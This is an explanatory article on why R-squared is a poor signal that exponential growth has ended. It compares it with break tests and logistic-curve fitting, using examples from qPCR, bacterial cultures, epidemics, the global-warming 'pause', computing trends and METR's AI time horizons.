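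R-squared gave no warning before any of the breaks. The Next Platform describes the entry speed as following a nearly unwavering exponential curve until June 2008, so R-squared was close to its maximum just before growth slowed. Several years earlier, *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing* had described the growth of computing performance over the previous 50 years as "very steady and continuous". For supercomputers, the earlier warning was the stall in chip clock speeds, which came about four years before the entry speed slowed and nine years before the total did.

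## Where is R-squared used to find the end of exponential growth?

Biologists often use the quality of a log-linear fit to find when DNA in a test tube, a bacterial culture or an epidemic is growing exponentially. They usually want to measure the growth rate, so they look for the stretch of data in which it is constant. The end of that stretch marks the end of exponential growth.

### Copying DNA in cycles

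The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen piece of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. Heat separates the two strands of each molecule, and an enzyme builds a matching strand for each one, so every cycle can double the number of copies. In quantitative PCR, a dye glows more brightly as DNA accumulates, and a machine records the brightness after each cycle.

Ruijter and van den Hoff (2025), in *Analysis of qPCR Data*, write the growth as

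$$N_C = N_0\,E^C$$

where $N_0$ is the number of copies at the start, $N_C$ is the number after $C$ cycles, and $E$ is the efficiency, the factor by which the copies multiply in each cycle. A perfect reaction has an $E$ of 2. Some papers give the efficiency as a percentage instead, so that 1.9 becomes 90 percent. Laboratories want to know $N_0$, which might be the amount of a virus in a sample. They estimate $E$ and calculate backwards from the cycle at which the brightness reaches a set level.

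The curve of brightness against cycle number has four phases. At first the copies multiply, but their glow is too faint to see above the background. In the exponential phase, the logarithm of brightness rises in a straight line. Then an ingredient runs short and efficiency falls, and finally the curve reaches a plateau. The visible exponential phase lasts only a few cycles, so the analyst has to find it.

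### The window with the best fit

Ramakers, Ruijter and colleagues (2003), in *Assumption-free analysis of quantitative real-time polymerase chain reaction (PCR) data*, introduced a method that became the program LinRegPCR. The method tries windows of at least four cycles, keeps the one with the highest correlation between cycle number and the logarithm of brightness, and calculates the efficiency from its slope. *Evaluation of sense-strand mRNA amplification by comparative quantitative PCR*, an early use of the method, followed its recommendations and discarded results with a correlation below 0.999, an R-squared of 0.998.

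Lengthening the window raises R-squared while growth is steady, but lowers it once the window extends into the slower phase, because the curve bends there. R-squared should therefore peak near the end of steady growth. Because the program compares windows on the same curve, users don't have to specify in advance what R-squared a normal curve should have.

However, the best-fitting line can have the wrong slope. Suppose the DNA in a perfect reaction gives brightness readings of 10, 20, 40 and 80, but the analyst leaves 2 units of background glow in the data, so the readings become 12, 22, 42 and 82. Their R-squared is 0.9995, which easily passes the threshold, but the fitted efficiency is 1.90 instead of 2. This error compounds when the analyst calculates backwards, so the estimate of $N_0$ is 2.8 times too high after 20 cycles and nearly 5 times too high after 30.

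Ruijter, Ramakers and colleagues (2009), in *Amplification efficiency*, revised the procedure because of this kind of bias. They showed that errors in the background estimate carry over directly into the efficiency and then grow exponentially in the final result. PCR machines usually estimated the background from the first few cycles, which the team considered unusable for this purpose. Untergasser, Ruijter and colleagues (2021), in *Web-based LinRegPCR*, describe the replacement:

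1. Start with a background estimate that is too high.
2. Split the exponential phase into a lower and an upper half, and fit a line to each.
3. Reduce the estimate until the upper half is steeper than the lower half, which means that the estimate is now too low.
4. Go back one step, halve the step size, and repeat until the two slopes differ by less than 0.0001.

This is a much more sensitive test for a bend than R-squared. In the invented example, the upper half is 10 percent steeper than the lower half, which is more than 250 times the permitted difference.

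The revised program also moves the window to where separate reactions for the same piece of DNA give the most similar efficiencies, rather than choosing it by its fit, and then uses the average of those efficiencies. Ruijter and colleagues found that averaging significantly reduced the variability and bias of the results. Choosing by fit remains an option, and *Amplification Efficiency of Quantitative PCR Reactions is Improved* used it to select the four to six points with the best correlation.

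LinRegPCR marks the end of the exponential phase at the cycle where brightness is accelerating most. A logistic curve is an S-shaped curve whose growth rate falls steadily as it rises toward its ceiling. On such a curve, acceleration peaks at 21 percent of the ceiling, when the growth rate has already fallen by 21 percent.

### A straight line with falling growth

Rutledge and Stewart (2008), in *Critical evaluation of methods used to determine amplification efficiency*, questioned whether the straight stretch is exponential. They amplified viral DNA from five starting amounts, from 19 to about 188,000 copies. Log-linear fits to six cycles of each curve had an average R-squared of 0.9991 and gave an average efficiency of 80 percent. But a standard curve, which estimates efficiency from the number of extra cycles each tenfold dilution needs, gave about 92 percent.

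They explained the gap with a model in which efficiency falls continuously as DNA accumulates. In noise-free data from this model, R-squared was still 0.9985 over six cycles in which efficiency dropped from 94 to 66 percent. That drop cut the growth rate by nearly a quarter, from 0.96 to 0.73 doublings per cycle, even though the growth looked exponential.

A second experiment tested whether the best-fit rule could detect a lower growth rate. Rutledge and Stewart added increasing amounts of the dye, which inhibits the reaction, and compared the efficiencies:

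| Relative amount of added dye | Standard curve | LinRegPCR, best-fit window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 87.5% |
| 1.0 | 96.2% | 89.6% |
| 1.5 | 94.1% | 84.6% |
| 2.0 | 90.9% | 90.8% |

The standard curve shows a steady decline, while the LinRegPCR values have no clear trend and are highest for the most inhibited reaction. Rutledge and Stewart blame much of the variation on the search for the highest R-squared, because the window's size and position change from one reaction to the next. These results apply to the 2003 rule, since they came a year before the revision.

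The dispute is not settled. Rutledge and Stewart were promoting their own rival method. Ruijter and van den Hoff, who helped develop LinRegPCR, maintain that efficiency is constant until an ingredient runs short, and they distrust standard curves because pipetting errors distort the dilutions. They also cite a 2013 comparison by the developers of several methods, in which averaging efficiencies gave more reproducible results than using a separate efficiency for each reaction. LinRegPCR did best in that comparison only if the measure of bias is left out, and Ruijter and van den Hoff consider that measure circular.

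In *Robust Quantification of Polymerase Chain Reactions Using Global Fitting*, simulated reactions with falling efficiency again produced logarithmic plots that looked straight. Because the simulation assumes this fall, it can't prove that real reactions behave the same way. But it confirms that an R-squared of 0.999 is compatible with both constant and falling efficiency.

### Bacterial cultures

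Bacteria in a fresh culture grow slowly at first, then exponentially, and then stop. Automated readers track this growth by optical density, which measures how much light the culture blocks. *Conserved collateral antibiotic susceptibility networks in diverse clinical strains of Escherichia coli* used readings taken every ten minutes and a program that accepted a fitted line only if its correlation was above 0.98, an R-squared of about 0.96.

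Several antibiotic-resistant strains failed this test because their cells clumped or grew unevenly, which made the readings noisy. The researchers ran more experiments and inspected the logarithmic plots by eye. If the program still failed, they fitted a line through at least five consecutive points that looked straight. These strains did have a phase of exponential growth, so the low correlation was a false alarm.

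*Evolutionary highways to persistent bacterial infection* slid a window of three to nine readings along each curve, using wider windows for noisier curves, and kept the fastest growth rate. It checked this method against lines fitted by hand. For a second growth medium with much more irregular curves, it used R-squared to judge data quality, discarding fits below 0.7 as impossible to analyse. It judged growth separately, classing cultures as not growing if their optical density had risen by less than 0.05.

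The fitting window can be chosen without measuring fit quality. *Growth‐mediated negative feedback shapes quantitative antibiotic response* fitted all cultures in one medium between optical densities of 0.02 and 0.2. The researchers already knew roughly where exponential growth occurred, so they didn't need to search for it.

### Epidemics

Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially because almost everyone an infected person meets can still catch the disease. Researchers use the growth rate to estimate the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. *The R0 package* (Obadia, Haneef and Boëlle, 2012) describes software that makes this estimate and helps the user choose the time window for it.

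The package calculates R-squared for many combinations of start and end dates and selects the combination with the highest value, with no minimum required. It uses a version of R-squared suited to counts, which replaces squared residuals with deviance. Obadia and colleagues explain that too long a window biases the estimated growth rate downwards, while too short a window makes it noisy.

They demonstrated the method on German data from the 1918 influenza pandemic. Their sample code tries all 225 windows that start between day 1 and day 15 and end between day 16 and day 30. The best fit ran from day 7 to day 22 and gave a reproduction number of 1.56, compared with 1.34 for the default window from the first case to the peak. Under their assumptions about how quickly one case leads to the next, this shortens the doubling time from about six days to about four. A second estimation method rose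 from 1.21 to 1.54 when it used its own best window, so the two methods agreed much better.

This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one epidemic whose true reproduction number nobody knows. Obadia and colleagues also compared the estimation methods on thousands of simulated epidemics. These had an unlimited supply of people to infect, so exponential growth never ended, and the simulations couldn't test whether the rule finds the end.

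Epidemiologists can also choose which period to fit based on how infection spreads. *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection* gives a rule of thumb that growth is roughly exponential until total infections exceed the square root of the population, which is 1,000 infections in a city of a million people.

### How a yearly technology record differs

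Yearly technology records are often evenly spaced, but they contain far fewer readings than a bacterial culture measured every ten minutes. Cheng and Thrash (2021), in *sparse-growth-curve*, note that most software for growth curves assumes frequent measurements. With only a few measurements, the estimated growth rate can be very uncertain. *Transmission Dynamics and Control of the 2025 Lumpy Skin Disease Epidemic* describes an outbreak of this cattle disease in Sardinia, where an automated procedure selected the first four weekly counts as the exponential phase. The estimated doubling time was 1.9 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 0.9 to 9.2 weeks. Four yearly measurements of a technology with similar scatter would leave its doubling time just as uncertain, with the interval in years instead of weeks.

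Four cycles are enough in PCR because the measurements are so precise. In the middle of the curve, Rutledge and Stewart's readings differed from their model by less than 0.2 percent on average, while the DNA nearly doubled each cycle at the start. For the transistor costs that Farmer and Lafond studied, the typical yearly shock was about half as large as the yearly improvement. With that much scatter, the position of the window with the highest R-squared may be due to chance. Persistent shocks make this worse because they create their own bends in the curve.

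Forecasters also have only one history of each technology to study, whereas a laboratory can amplify the same piece of DNA in several wells. LinRegPCR now places its window where the efficiencies of those reactions agree most closely. Forecasters can compare related technologies, but these are not true replicates. For example, processor clock speeds and the speed needed to enter the TOP500 both slowed because Dennard scaling ended, but they slowed four years apart.

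Researchers know that growth in a PCR reaction, a culture or an epidemic will end, because the reaction runs out of ingredients, the culture out of nutrients and the epidemic out of people to infect. They only have to find out when, whereas a technology forecaster has to ask whether growth has ended at all. Individual designs reach physical limits, but engineers sometimes find a way around them, as they did by adding processor cores when clock speeds stalled.

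The most important difference is that biologists usually have the whole curve, while a forecaster asking whether a technology has just begun to slow has only part of it. LinRegPCR reconstructs the exponential phase by working down from the start of the plateau, and by default it excludes any reaction that hasn't reached one. The default window in the R0 package ends at the peak of the epidemic, which an analyst can identify only once cases have fallen. Obadia and colleagues warn that during an outbreak, late reports make the latest case counts too low, which can look like a slowdown.

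## Which statistics detect a slowdown sooner?

Several standard tests compare recent data with the earlier trend, and most of them detect a slowdown sooner than R-squared does. The invented series below illustrates them. In it, performance doubles every year until year 10 and every two years after that, with scatter of up to 0.2 doublings, or about 15 percent.

| Year | Logarithm (base 2) | Residual from one line | Scaled forecast error |
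|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −0.47 | |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.62 | |
| 3 | 3.2 | −0.07 | +0.29 |
| 4 | 4.0 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 4.9 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 6.2 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| 7 | 6.8 | +0.14 | −0.21 |
| 8 | 7.9 | +0.39 | −0.03 |
| 9 | 9.1 | +0.75 | +0.15 |
| 10 | 10.0 | +0.80 | +0.02 |
| 11 | 10.7 | +0.65 | −0.23 |
| 12 | 10.9 | +0.002 | −0.82 |
| 13 | 11.6 | −0.15 | −0.79 |
| 14 | 11.8 | −0.79 | −1.20 |
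| 15 | 12.6 | −0.84 | −0.97 |

The third column is based on a single line fitted to all 15 years, which has an R-squared of 0.981, compared with 0.998 for the first ten years alone. The last column shows how each year compares with a line fitted only to the years before it.

### The order of the residuals

The residuals are negative for five years, positive for seven and negative for three, which makes three runs. If the signs came in random order, eight negatives and seven positives would form about 8.5 runs on average, and three or fewer would occur about 0.2 percent of the time. The Durbin-Watson statistic is 0.43, far below the 2 expected for unrelated residuals.

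The last run is negative, as it was for machine A, the slowing machine in the earlier example, so the change is a slowdown.

### Recent growth and curvature

A forecaster can also fit a line to the latest five years. Its slope is 0.47 doublings a year, and the standard error of the slope is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_t (t-\bar{t})^2}} = \frac{0.182}{\sqrt{10}} = 0.057$$

where $s$ is the typical residual. With only five points, a 95 percent interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, from 0.29 to 0.65. The interval for the first ten years is 0.96 to 1.04. R-squared for the latest five years is 0.957, which gives no hint that growth has halved.

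A squared time term uses the whole record:

$$Y_t = a + b\,t + c\,t^2$$

The growth rate is then $b + 2ct$, so a negative $c$ means that growth is slowing. In this series, $c$ is −0.027 with a standard error of 0.0043, a t-ratio of −6.3. The sign of $c$ distinguishes a slowdown from a speed-up, but the curve gets the timing wrong because it spreads the change over all 15 years, with growth falling from 1.23 doublings a year to 0.47.

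### A break at a known date

Sometimes a forecaster has an outside reason to suspect a particular date, such as the end of Dennard scaling. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, asks whether two lines fit much better than one. Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, in *strucchange*, an introduction to software for these tests, give the statistic, which in its usual scaled form is

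$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/k}{S_2/(n-2k)}$$

Here $S_1$ is the sum of squared residuals from one line, $S_2$ is the sum from separate lines before and after the break, $n$ is the number of points, and $k$ is the number of coefficients in each line (two, the intercept and the slope).

For a break after year 10, $S_1$ is 3.93 and $S_2$ is 0.30, so $F$ is 67. If there were no break and the errors were independent and normal, $F$ would exceed 3.98 only 5 percent of the time. The test divides the improvement in fit by the remaining scatter, so a long earlier rise doesn't delay detection as it does with R-squared.

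The two lines don't have to meet, so the Chow test reacts to a jump in level as well as a change in growth. To test only for a change in growth, an analyst can join the lines:

$$Y_t = a + b\,t + d\,\max(t-10,\,0)$$

The coefficient $d$, the change in the growth rate, is −0.50 doublings a year, with a 95 percent interval from −0.60 to −0.41. A forecaster can read the size of the slowdown from $d$ but not from R-squared.

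### A break at an unknown date

If the date of the slowdown is unknown, the analyst can calculate $F$ for every plausible date and take the largest value. In this series, $F$ is 66 for a break after year 9, 67 after year 10 and 63 after year 11. The slowdown is clear, but these values are so close that its date is uncertain by at least a year.

The largest of many $F$ values needs a higher threshold, because each extra date is another chance for noise to look like a break. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out thresholds for this search in 1993. They are so hard to calculate that Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, had to correct some of his own. With the usual range of dates, his original 5 percent threshold for eight coefficients produced a false break 8.4 percent of the time.

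In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) recommends searching for a break only in the middle 70 percent of the record, because estimates too close to either end are misleading. This is a serious limitation for forecasters, who care most about the most recent data.

The published thresholds also assume that the explanatory variables have no trend, but in a log-linear fit the explanatory variable is time. For growth trends, it is safer to simulate many steady series with the same length and scatter, run the same search on each, and see how often the largest $F$ is at least as large as the real one. A cruder option, the Bonferroni correction, is to multiply the p-value at the best date by the number of dates searched.

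The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method finds the set of dates that gives the smallest total squared error without trying every combination separately. Hansen describes a simpler procedure for forecasters who need only the latest break. They test the full record, split it if there is a break, test the later part, and continue until no more breaks appear, although fifteen yearly points don't allow many splits.

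### Running totals of forecast errors

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, starts with the difference between each new value and the forecast from all earlier years. The scaled error for year $r$ is

$$w_r = \frac{Y_r - \hat{Y}_r}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{r-1} + \frac{(r-\bar{t})^2}{\sum_{i<r}(i-\bar{t})^2}}}$$

where $\hat{Y}_r$ is the forecast and $\bar{t}$ is the average of the earlier years. The denominator allows for uncertainty in the fitted line, so that the errors have the same variance while growth is steady. For a straight line, the running total is

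$$W_r = \frac{w_3 + w_4 + \dots + w_r}{\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{n-2}}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the scaled errors. While growth is steady, positive and negative errors mostly cancel. After a slowdown they are mostly negative and the total drifts downwards. The 5 percent test signals a break if the total ever crosses a boundary that widens steadily from 0.95 at the start to 2.84 at the end.

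In the example, CUSUM misses the slowdown even though all five forecasts after year 10 were too high. The running total reaches only −2.25 because $\hat{\sigma}$ includes the errors caused by the slowdown, which raise it from 0.16 to 0.47. Zeileis and colleagues mention alternative boundaries that can improve detection of early and late breaks in a related version of the test.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by estimating the scatter from the first ten years and keeping it fixed. The errors for years 11 and 12 are then −1.5 and −5.2 standard deviations, which is clear evidence after two slow years.

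### Which test signals first?

The next table shows when each test would first have reached the 5 percent level if an analyst had repeated it every year with the data available at the time. Slow growth begins in year 11.

| Statistic | First signal | Result in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Latest forecast error | Year 12 | 4.9 standard errors too low |
| Chow test, known date | Year 12 | F = 14.5, threshold 4.46 |
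| Search over nine dates, Bonferroni | Year 12 | p about 0.02 |
| Growth over latest five years | Year 13 | 0.59, interval 0.38 to 0.80 |
| Squared time term | Year 13 | t = −3.5 |
| Runs of residual signs | Year 14 | p about 0.005 |
| CUSUM, scatter from whole record | None by year 15 | −2.25, boundary −2.84 |

The forecast error is the simplest of these tests, and none of the others detects a slowdown sooner. In year 12, performance was about half of what the trend over the previous 11 years predicted.

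R-squared fell just below 0.99 in year 13, so in data this clean, a threshold of 0.99 would have been only a year behind. A 0.95 threshold would have given no signal by year 15.

### Short and noisy records

The example has less scatter than data on many technologies. If the scatter were half a doubling, growth of one doubling a year would be much harder to distinguish from growth at half that rate. The following table gives the approximate chance that the joined-line test detects the slowdown, assuming that the test uses a 5 percent threshold and the correct date for the slowdown, and that the errors are independent.

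| Years of slow growth after ten fast years | Chance of detection | Typical R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.978 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.976 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.973 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.970 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.967 |

R-squared is typically 0.976 before the slowdown. It rises slightly in the first slow year and then falls by about 0.01 over the next four. That change is too small for a forecaster to notice. The break test does much better, but it still misses more than two in five slowdowns after three years.

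A slowdown is easier to detect in a longer record. With three slow years, the chance of detection is about 40 percent in a record of ten points, 57 percent in one of 13 and 76 percent in one of 20. Searching for the date of the slowdown lowers all these chances because it requires a higher threshold.

Andrews also designed a test for changes in the last few observations, which Hansen describes. It measures how unusual the latest stretch is compared with every earlier stretch of the same length. If 12 years of data precede the latest three, there are only ten earlier stretches, so the p-value can change only in steps of 0.1.

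Standard thresholds can fail even in much longer records. Hansen tested an equation for forecasting US GDP on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The large-sample formula gave a p-value of 0.008, apparently strong evidence of a break. When he simulated the test with the actual data structure, the p-value rose to 0.106. The 90 percent interval for the break date also depended on the method, running from 1979 to 1982 with one and from 1981 to the end of the record with the other.

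### Errors that carry over from year to year

The tests above treat yearly errors as independent. If bad years tend to follow bad years, several low values in a row are more likely without a real slowdown, and the tests will report too many breaks. For example, if half of each year's deviation carries over to the next, the variance of the fitted coefficients triples in a long record. A nominal 5 percent Chow test then reports a false break about 37 percent of the time, even when the analyst chose the date in advance.

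The extreme case is a random walk, in which each year's entire deviation from the trend carries over to the next. An analyst can allow for this by comparing yearly changes in the logarithm of performance instead of fitting lines. In the example, the average change is 0.99 doublings for the nine changes up to year 10 and 0.52 for the five after it. The t-ratio for the difference is −3.0, compared with −11.9 for the joined-line test on the same data.

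A t-ratio of −3.0 has a p-value of about 0.01, which is good evidence of a slowdown if the date was known in advance. If the analyst picked the best of ten dates, the Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to about 0.1. The same slowdown can also look certain or doubtful depending on what the analyst assumes about how shocks behave, and 15 years of data may not show which assumption is right.

### Checking every year

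A test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm in one out of 20 series with no slowdown, but only if the analyst runs it once. Ten independent checks would give at least one false alarm 40 percent of the time. Yearly checks share most of their data, so the real figure is usually lower, but still well above 5 percent.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. For example, a forecaster might track a technology that doubles every year, with independent scatter of half a doubling, and know the old trend line exactly. Each year the forecaster checks how far the latest value is below that line.

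| Shortfall that raises the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in ten years of steady growth | Average years to an alarm after growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 standard deviations | 50% | 1.9 |
| 2 standard deviations | 21% | 2.3 |
| 2.5 standard deviations | 6% | 2.8 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.3% | 3.3 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 standard deviations delays detection by about a year but removes most of the false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the decision. A company about to order a factory might accept more false alarms than a researcher about to announce the end of a trend.

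Monitoring methods control the total chance of a false alarm instead of the chance at each check. Zeileis and colleagues explain that the analyst must choose the error level and a history period without breaks before new data arrive. As an example, they monitored the relationship between American incomes and spending, using 1986 to 1989 as the history period. One version detected a change in December 1991, and another with a shorter moving window detected it two months earlier.

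### The claimed pause in global warming

Choosing dates after looking at the data was a central mistake in the debate over global warming after 2000. Temperatures seemed to rise more slowly for about 15 years, and Risbey (2018) counted more than 200 climate articles about a "pause" or "hiatus". Most calculated a trend over a decade or two and compared it with other periods or with estimated trends. These trends are linear in degrees rather than in logarithms, but the tests work the same way.

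Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, examined a claim that warming was significantly slower from 2001 to 2014 than from 1972 to 2000. In HadCRUT4, a British temperature dataset with a large gap in the Arctic, the trend had fallen from 0.0172 to 0.0030 degrees Celsius a year. Yearly temperatures scattered around the earlier trend by about 0.10 degrees, which gives a 14-year slope a standard error of about 0.007. The later trend was therefore about two standard errors below the earlier one. A single randomly chosen period had less than a 2 percent chance of a trend that low.

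But people singled out 2001 to 2014 because its trend was low, rather than choosing it at random. Rahmstorf and colleagues compared this with rolling two dice until both show a one and then claiming that the dice are loaded.

To correct for the selection of the period, they simulated 10,000 temperature records from 1972 to 2014, each with the old trend and random yearly scatter. They counted how many contained at least one 14-year stretch with a trend as low as the observed one. They repeated the test for 2000 to 2012, another period people had suggested, and for GISTEMP, a NASA dataset that fills in much of the Arctic.

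| Dataset | Period | Earlier trend (°C a year) | Trend in the "pause" | Simulations with a trend at least as low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT4 | 2001–2014 | 0.0172 | 0.0030 | 31% |
| GISTEMP | 2001–2014 | 0.0173 | 0.0074 | 73% |
| HadCRUT4 | 2000–2012 | 0.0177 | 0.0056 | 65% |
| GISTEMP | 2000–2012 | 0.0179 | 0.0103 | 96% |

An apparent slowdown that seemed to have less than a one-in-50 chance of occurring would thus appear somewhere in nearly a third of records with steady warming. In the last case, finding one would have been more likely than not. The simulations slightly favour the claim, because they treat the 14-year length as fixed in advance and assume that yearly errors are independent.

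Rahmstorf and colleagues also found that many analyses had compared two separate trend lines with a jump between them, without counting the jump as an extra parameter. The Chow test, which does count it, gave p-values for a break in 2001 of 0.0635 for HadCRUT4 and 0.295 for a NOAA dataset, before any correction for choosing the date. When they joined the lines, none of the five datasets showed a change with even 80 percent confidence. A search over all dates, with data up to 2016, found no change after 1980, and no acceleration despite three record-hot years in a row.

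They acknowledged that noise could still hide a small change. With a standard error of 0.007, a real halving of the trend over 14 years would be only about 1.3 standard errors. A two-sided 5 percent test would detect it about a quarter of the time, even with a date chosen in advance. The data therefore neither established a slowdown nor ruled out a moderate one.

### Six technology trends that sped up

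A poor fit to a straight line can also mean that growth has sped up. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues reanalysed six trends that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had fitted as exponentials. The trends covered data storage, transmission and computing speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six datasets went back to the nineteenth century, and all six included only results that set a new best.

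The residuals from the original fits showed that the logarithms did not follow a straight line and that the errors were not independent. Nagy and colleagues therefore used a more flexible model:

$$\ln y(t) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\big(1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)\big) + \varepsilon(t)$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the model is an ordinary exponential. Otherwise the growth rate is $\beta/(1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t))$. The doubling time is $\ln 2$ divided by that rate, so it changes by $\lambda \ln 2$ every year. If $\lambda$ is negative, the doubling time keeps shrinking.

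They also allowed errors to persist from year to year. The correlation between the errors in years $t$ and $t'$ was $e^{-|t-t'|/\rho}$, where $\rho$ sets how quickly it fades. With this correction, $\lambda$ was negative and statistically significant in all six cases.

They tried two other kinds of accelerating growth. One was a pair of joined exponentials with an unknown break date, like the joined-line test. The other was a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. To compare the models, they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Like the Akaike criterion that Burg and Ausubel used for Intel chips, it gives better models lower scores:

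$$\text{BIC} = p\,\ln n - 2\ln L$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of data points and $L$ is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the model. The joined exponentials did better than the flexible model in five of the six cases, and the double exponential did worse than the flexible model in four. But the differences were too small to rank the three models.

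The evidence against a single exponential is stronger. Besides the significant values of $\lambda$, a likelihood-ratio test rejected the single exponential in favour of two joined ones for all six trends. Those p-values may be too small if the test used standard thresholds, because the break date was unknown. Estimating $\lambda$ doesn't involve a search over dates, so its values are better evidence. However, the six results are not independent, since each pair of trends measures the same kind of technology with and without cost.

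The fitted curves were close together over the observed period but far apart when extended beyond it. The flexible model predicts a date when the doubling time reaches zero and performance becomes infinite, which is physically impossible. Nagy and colleagues called goodness of fit alone "a dangerous criterion" for choosing a curve and warned that their own models might not predict future performance.

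Later work does not settle whether the acceleration is general. Singh and colleagues still concluded in 2020 that individual technologies improve at constant yearly rates over the long term. Progress in some parts of computing also slowed while the longer trend was speeding up. For example, Rieber notes that the cost of SRAM, a fast computer memory, fell steeply from 1980 to 1990 and more slowly afterward.

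### A procedure for analysts

1. Before looking at new data, choose a history period, fit a line to its logarithms and record the typical scatter. Choose an alarm threshold from the false alarm rate that the decision can tolerate.
2. Each year, compare the new value with the forecast and its uncertainty. Plot the residuals in order and look for a run of negative ones at the end.
3. If the alarm goes off, check for measurement errors, new definitions and changes in the mix of products.
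4. Estimate the growth rate since the suspected break, with an interval, and compare it with the earlier rate.
5. Use the Chow test or joined lines if outside evidence supplies the date. Otherwise search over dates, and simulate steady growth to see how often the same search gives an equally strong result.
6. Repeat the comparison on yearly changes, in case shocks persist.
7. Report the estimated fall in growth with its interval. If there is no clear break, report how large a slowdown would have to be for the test to detect it.

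## Can comparing curves reveal an approaching ceiling?

Break tests detect a fall in growth that has already happened. To look further ahead, some forecasters compare how well the data fit an exponential and a logistic curve, which has a ceiling. If the logistic curve fits better, they use its estimated ceiling to judge how much growth is left. But the two curves are almost the same until performance has covered a good part of the distance to the ceiling.

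### How a logistic curve imitates an exponential

A logistic curve with ceiling $K$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_i)}}$$

where $r$ is the early growth rate and $t_i$ is the date of the inflection point. At that date performance is at half its ceiling and absolute growth is fastest. Long before it, the curve is nearly identical to the exponential $K e^{r(t-t_i)}$. Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives

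$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{r(t-t_i)}} = 1 - p$$

where $p = P/K$ is the share of the ceiling that performance has reached. The growth rate of the logistic curve is $r(1-p)$, so it falls in the same proportion. At a tenth of the ceiling, performance is 10 percent below the exponential and the growth rate is 10 percent below its early value.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate as a share of the original | Doublings below the exponential | Time to the inflection point, in early doubling times |
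|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.15 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.3 | 3.2 past it |

At the inflection point, the growth rate has halved, but performance is only one doubling below the exponential curve. In a record that covers ten or more doublings, ordinary scatter in the data can hide much of that gap.

To find the ceiling early, a forecaster has to infer it from a small fall in the growth rate. If $k$ is the current growth rate, then

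$$K = \frac{P}{1 - k/r}$$

Suppose growth appears to have slowed by 10 percent, plus or minus 10 percentage points. The best estimate of the ceiling is then ten times current performance. But if growth has really slowed by 20 percent, the ceiling is only five times current performance, and if it hasn't slowed at all, the data contain no sign of a ceiling.

Epidemics have the same problem, even though they certainly have a ceiling. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, added lockdowns to a standard model of how infection spreads and fitted it to Spanish COVID-19 data. They used a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best set. They could not tell from a slowdown in new infections during the growth phase when infections would peak, or even whether the lockdown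 was strict enough to make them fall.

Castro and colleagues' forecasts were reliable for a short time, after which the plausible paths spread apart very quickly. The same thing happened with simulated data that contained no errors, so poor data was not the cause, and larger datasets did not necessarily help. They concluded that forecasters can give only probabilities for the different outcomes.

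### METR's time horizons

The same question is now at the centre of a dispute over AI. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's measure of progress, the 50 percent time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. They measured it in three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempted most of 170 software tasks, which ranged from choosing the right file in a few seconds to projects of many hours. The researchers recorded how long successful attempts took, and estimated the length of the tasks that no one had completed under timed conditions.
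2. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times.
3. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes one model's results on short and long tasks. Whether horizons follow a logistic curve over the years is a separate question.

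Kwa and colleagues then fitted a log-linear trend to the models' horizons by release date. The horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95 percent interval from 166 to 240 days. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. They also found that o3 was above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), which suggested that growth might have sped up.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR's fit had an R-squared of 0.98 and that METR took this as strong evidence of exponential growth. The evidence is weak, because a log-linear fit can have an even higher R-squared when growth is slowing. Suppose horizons had exactly followed a logistic curve with an early doubling time of 207 days and an inflection point on 6 June 2025. A log-linear fit to that curve at the release dates of the 15 models analysed in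 the paper would have an R-squared of 0.992, even though growth would have slowed by 63 percent by the last release in November 2025.

One reason is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out years before most of the other models and account for about two-thirds of the variation in release dates. The fit therefore depends heavily on the overall growth since 2019, while any slowdown would affect only the most recent models.

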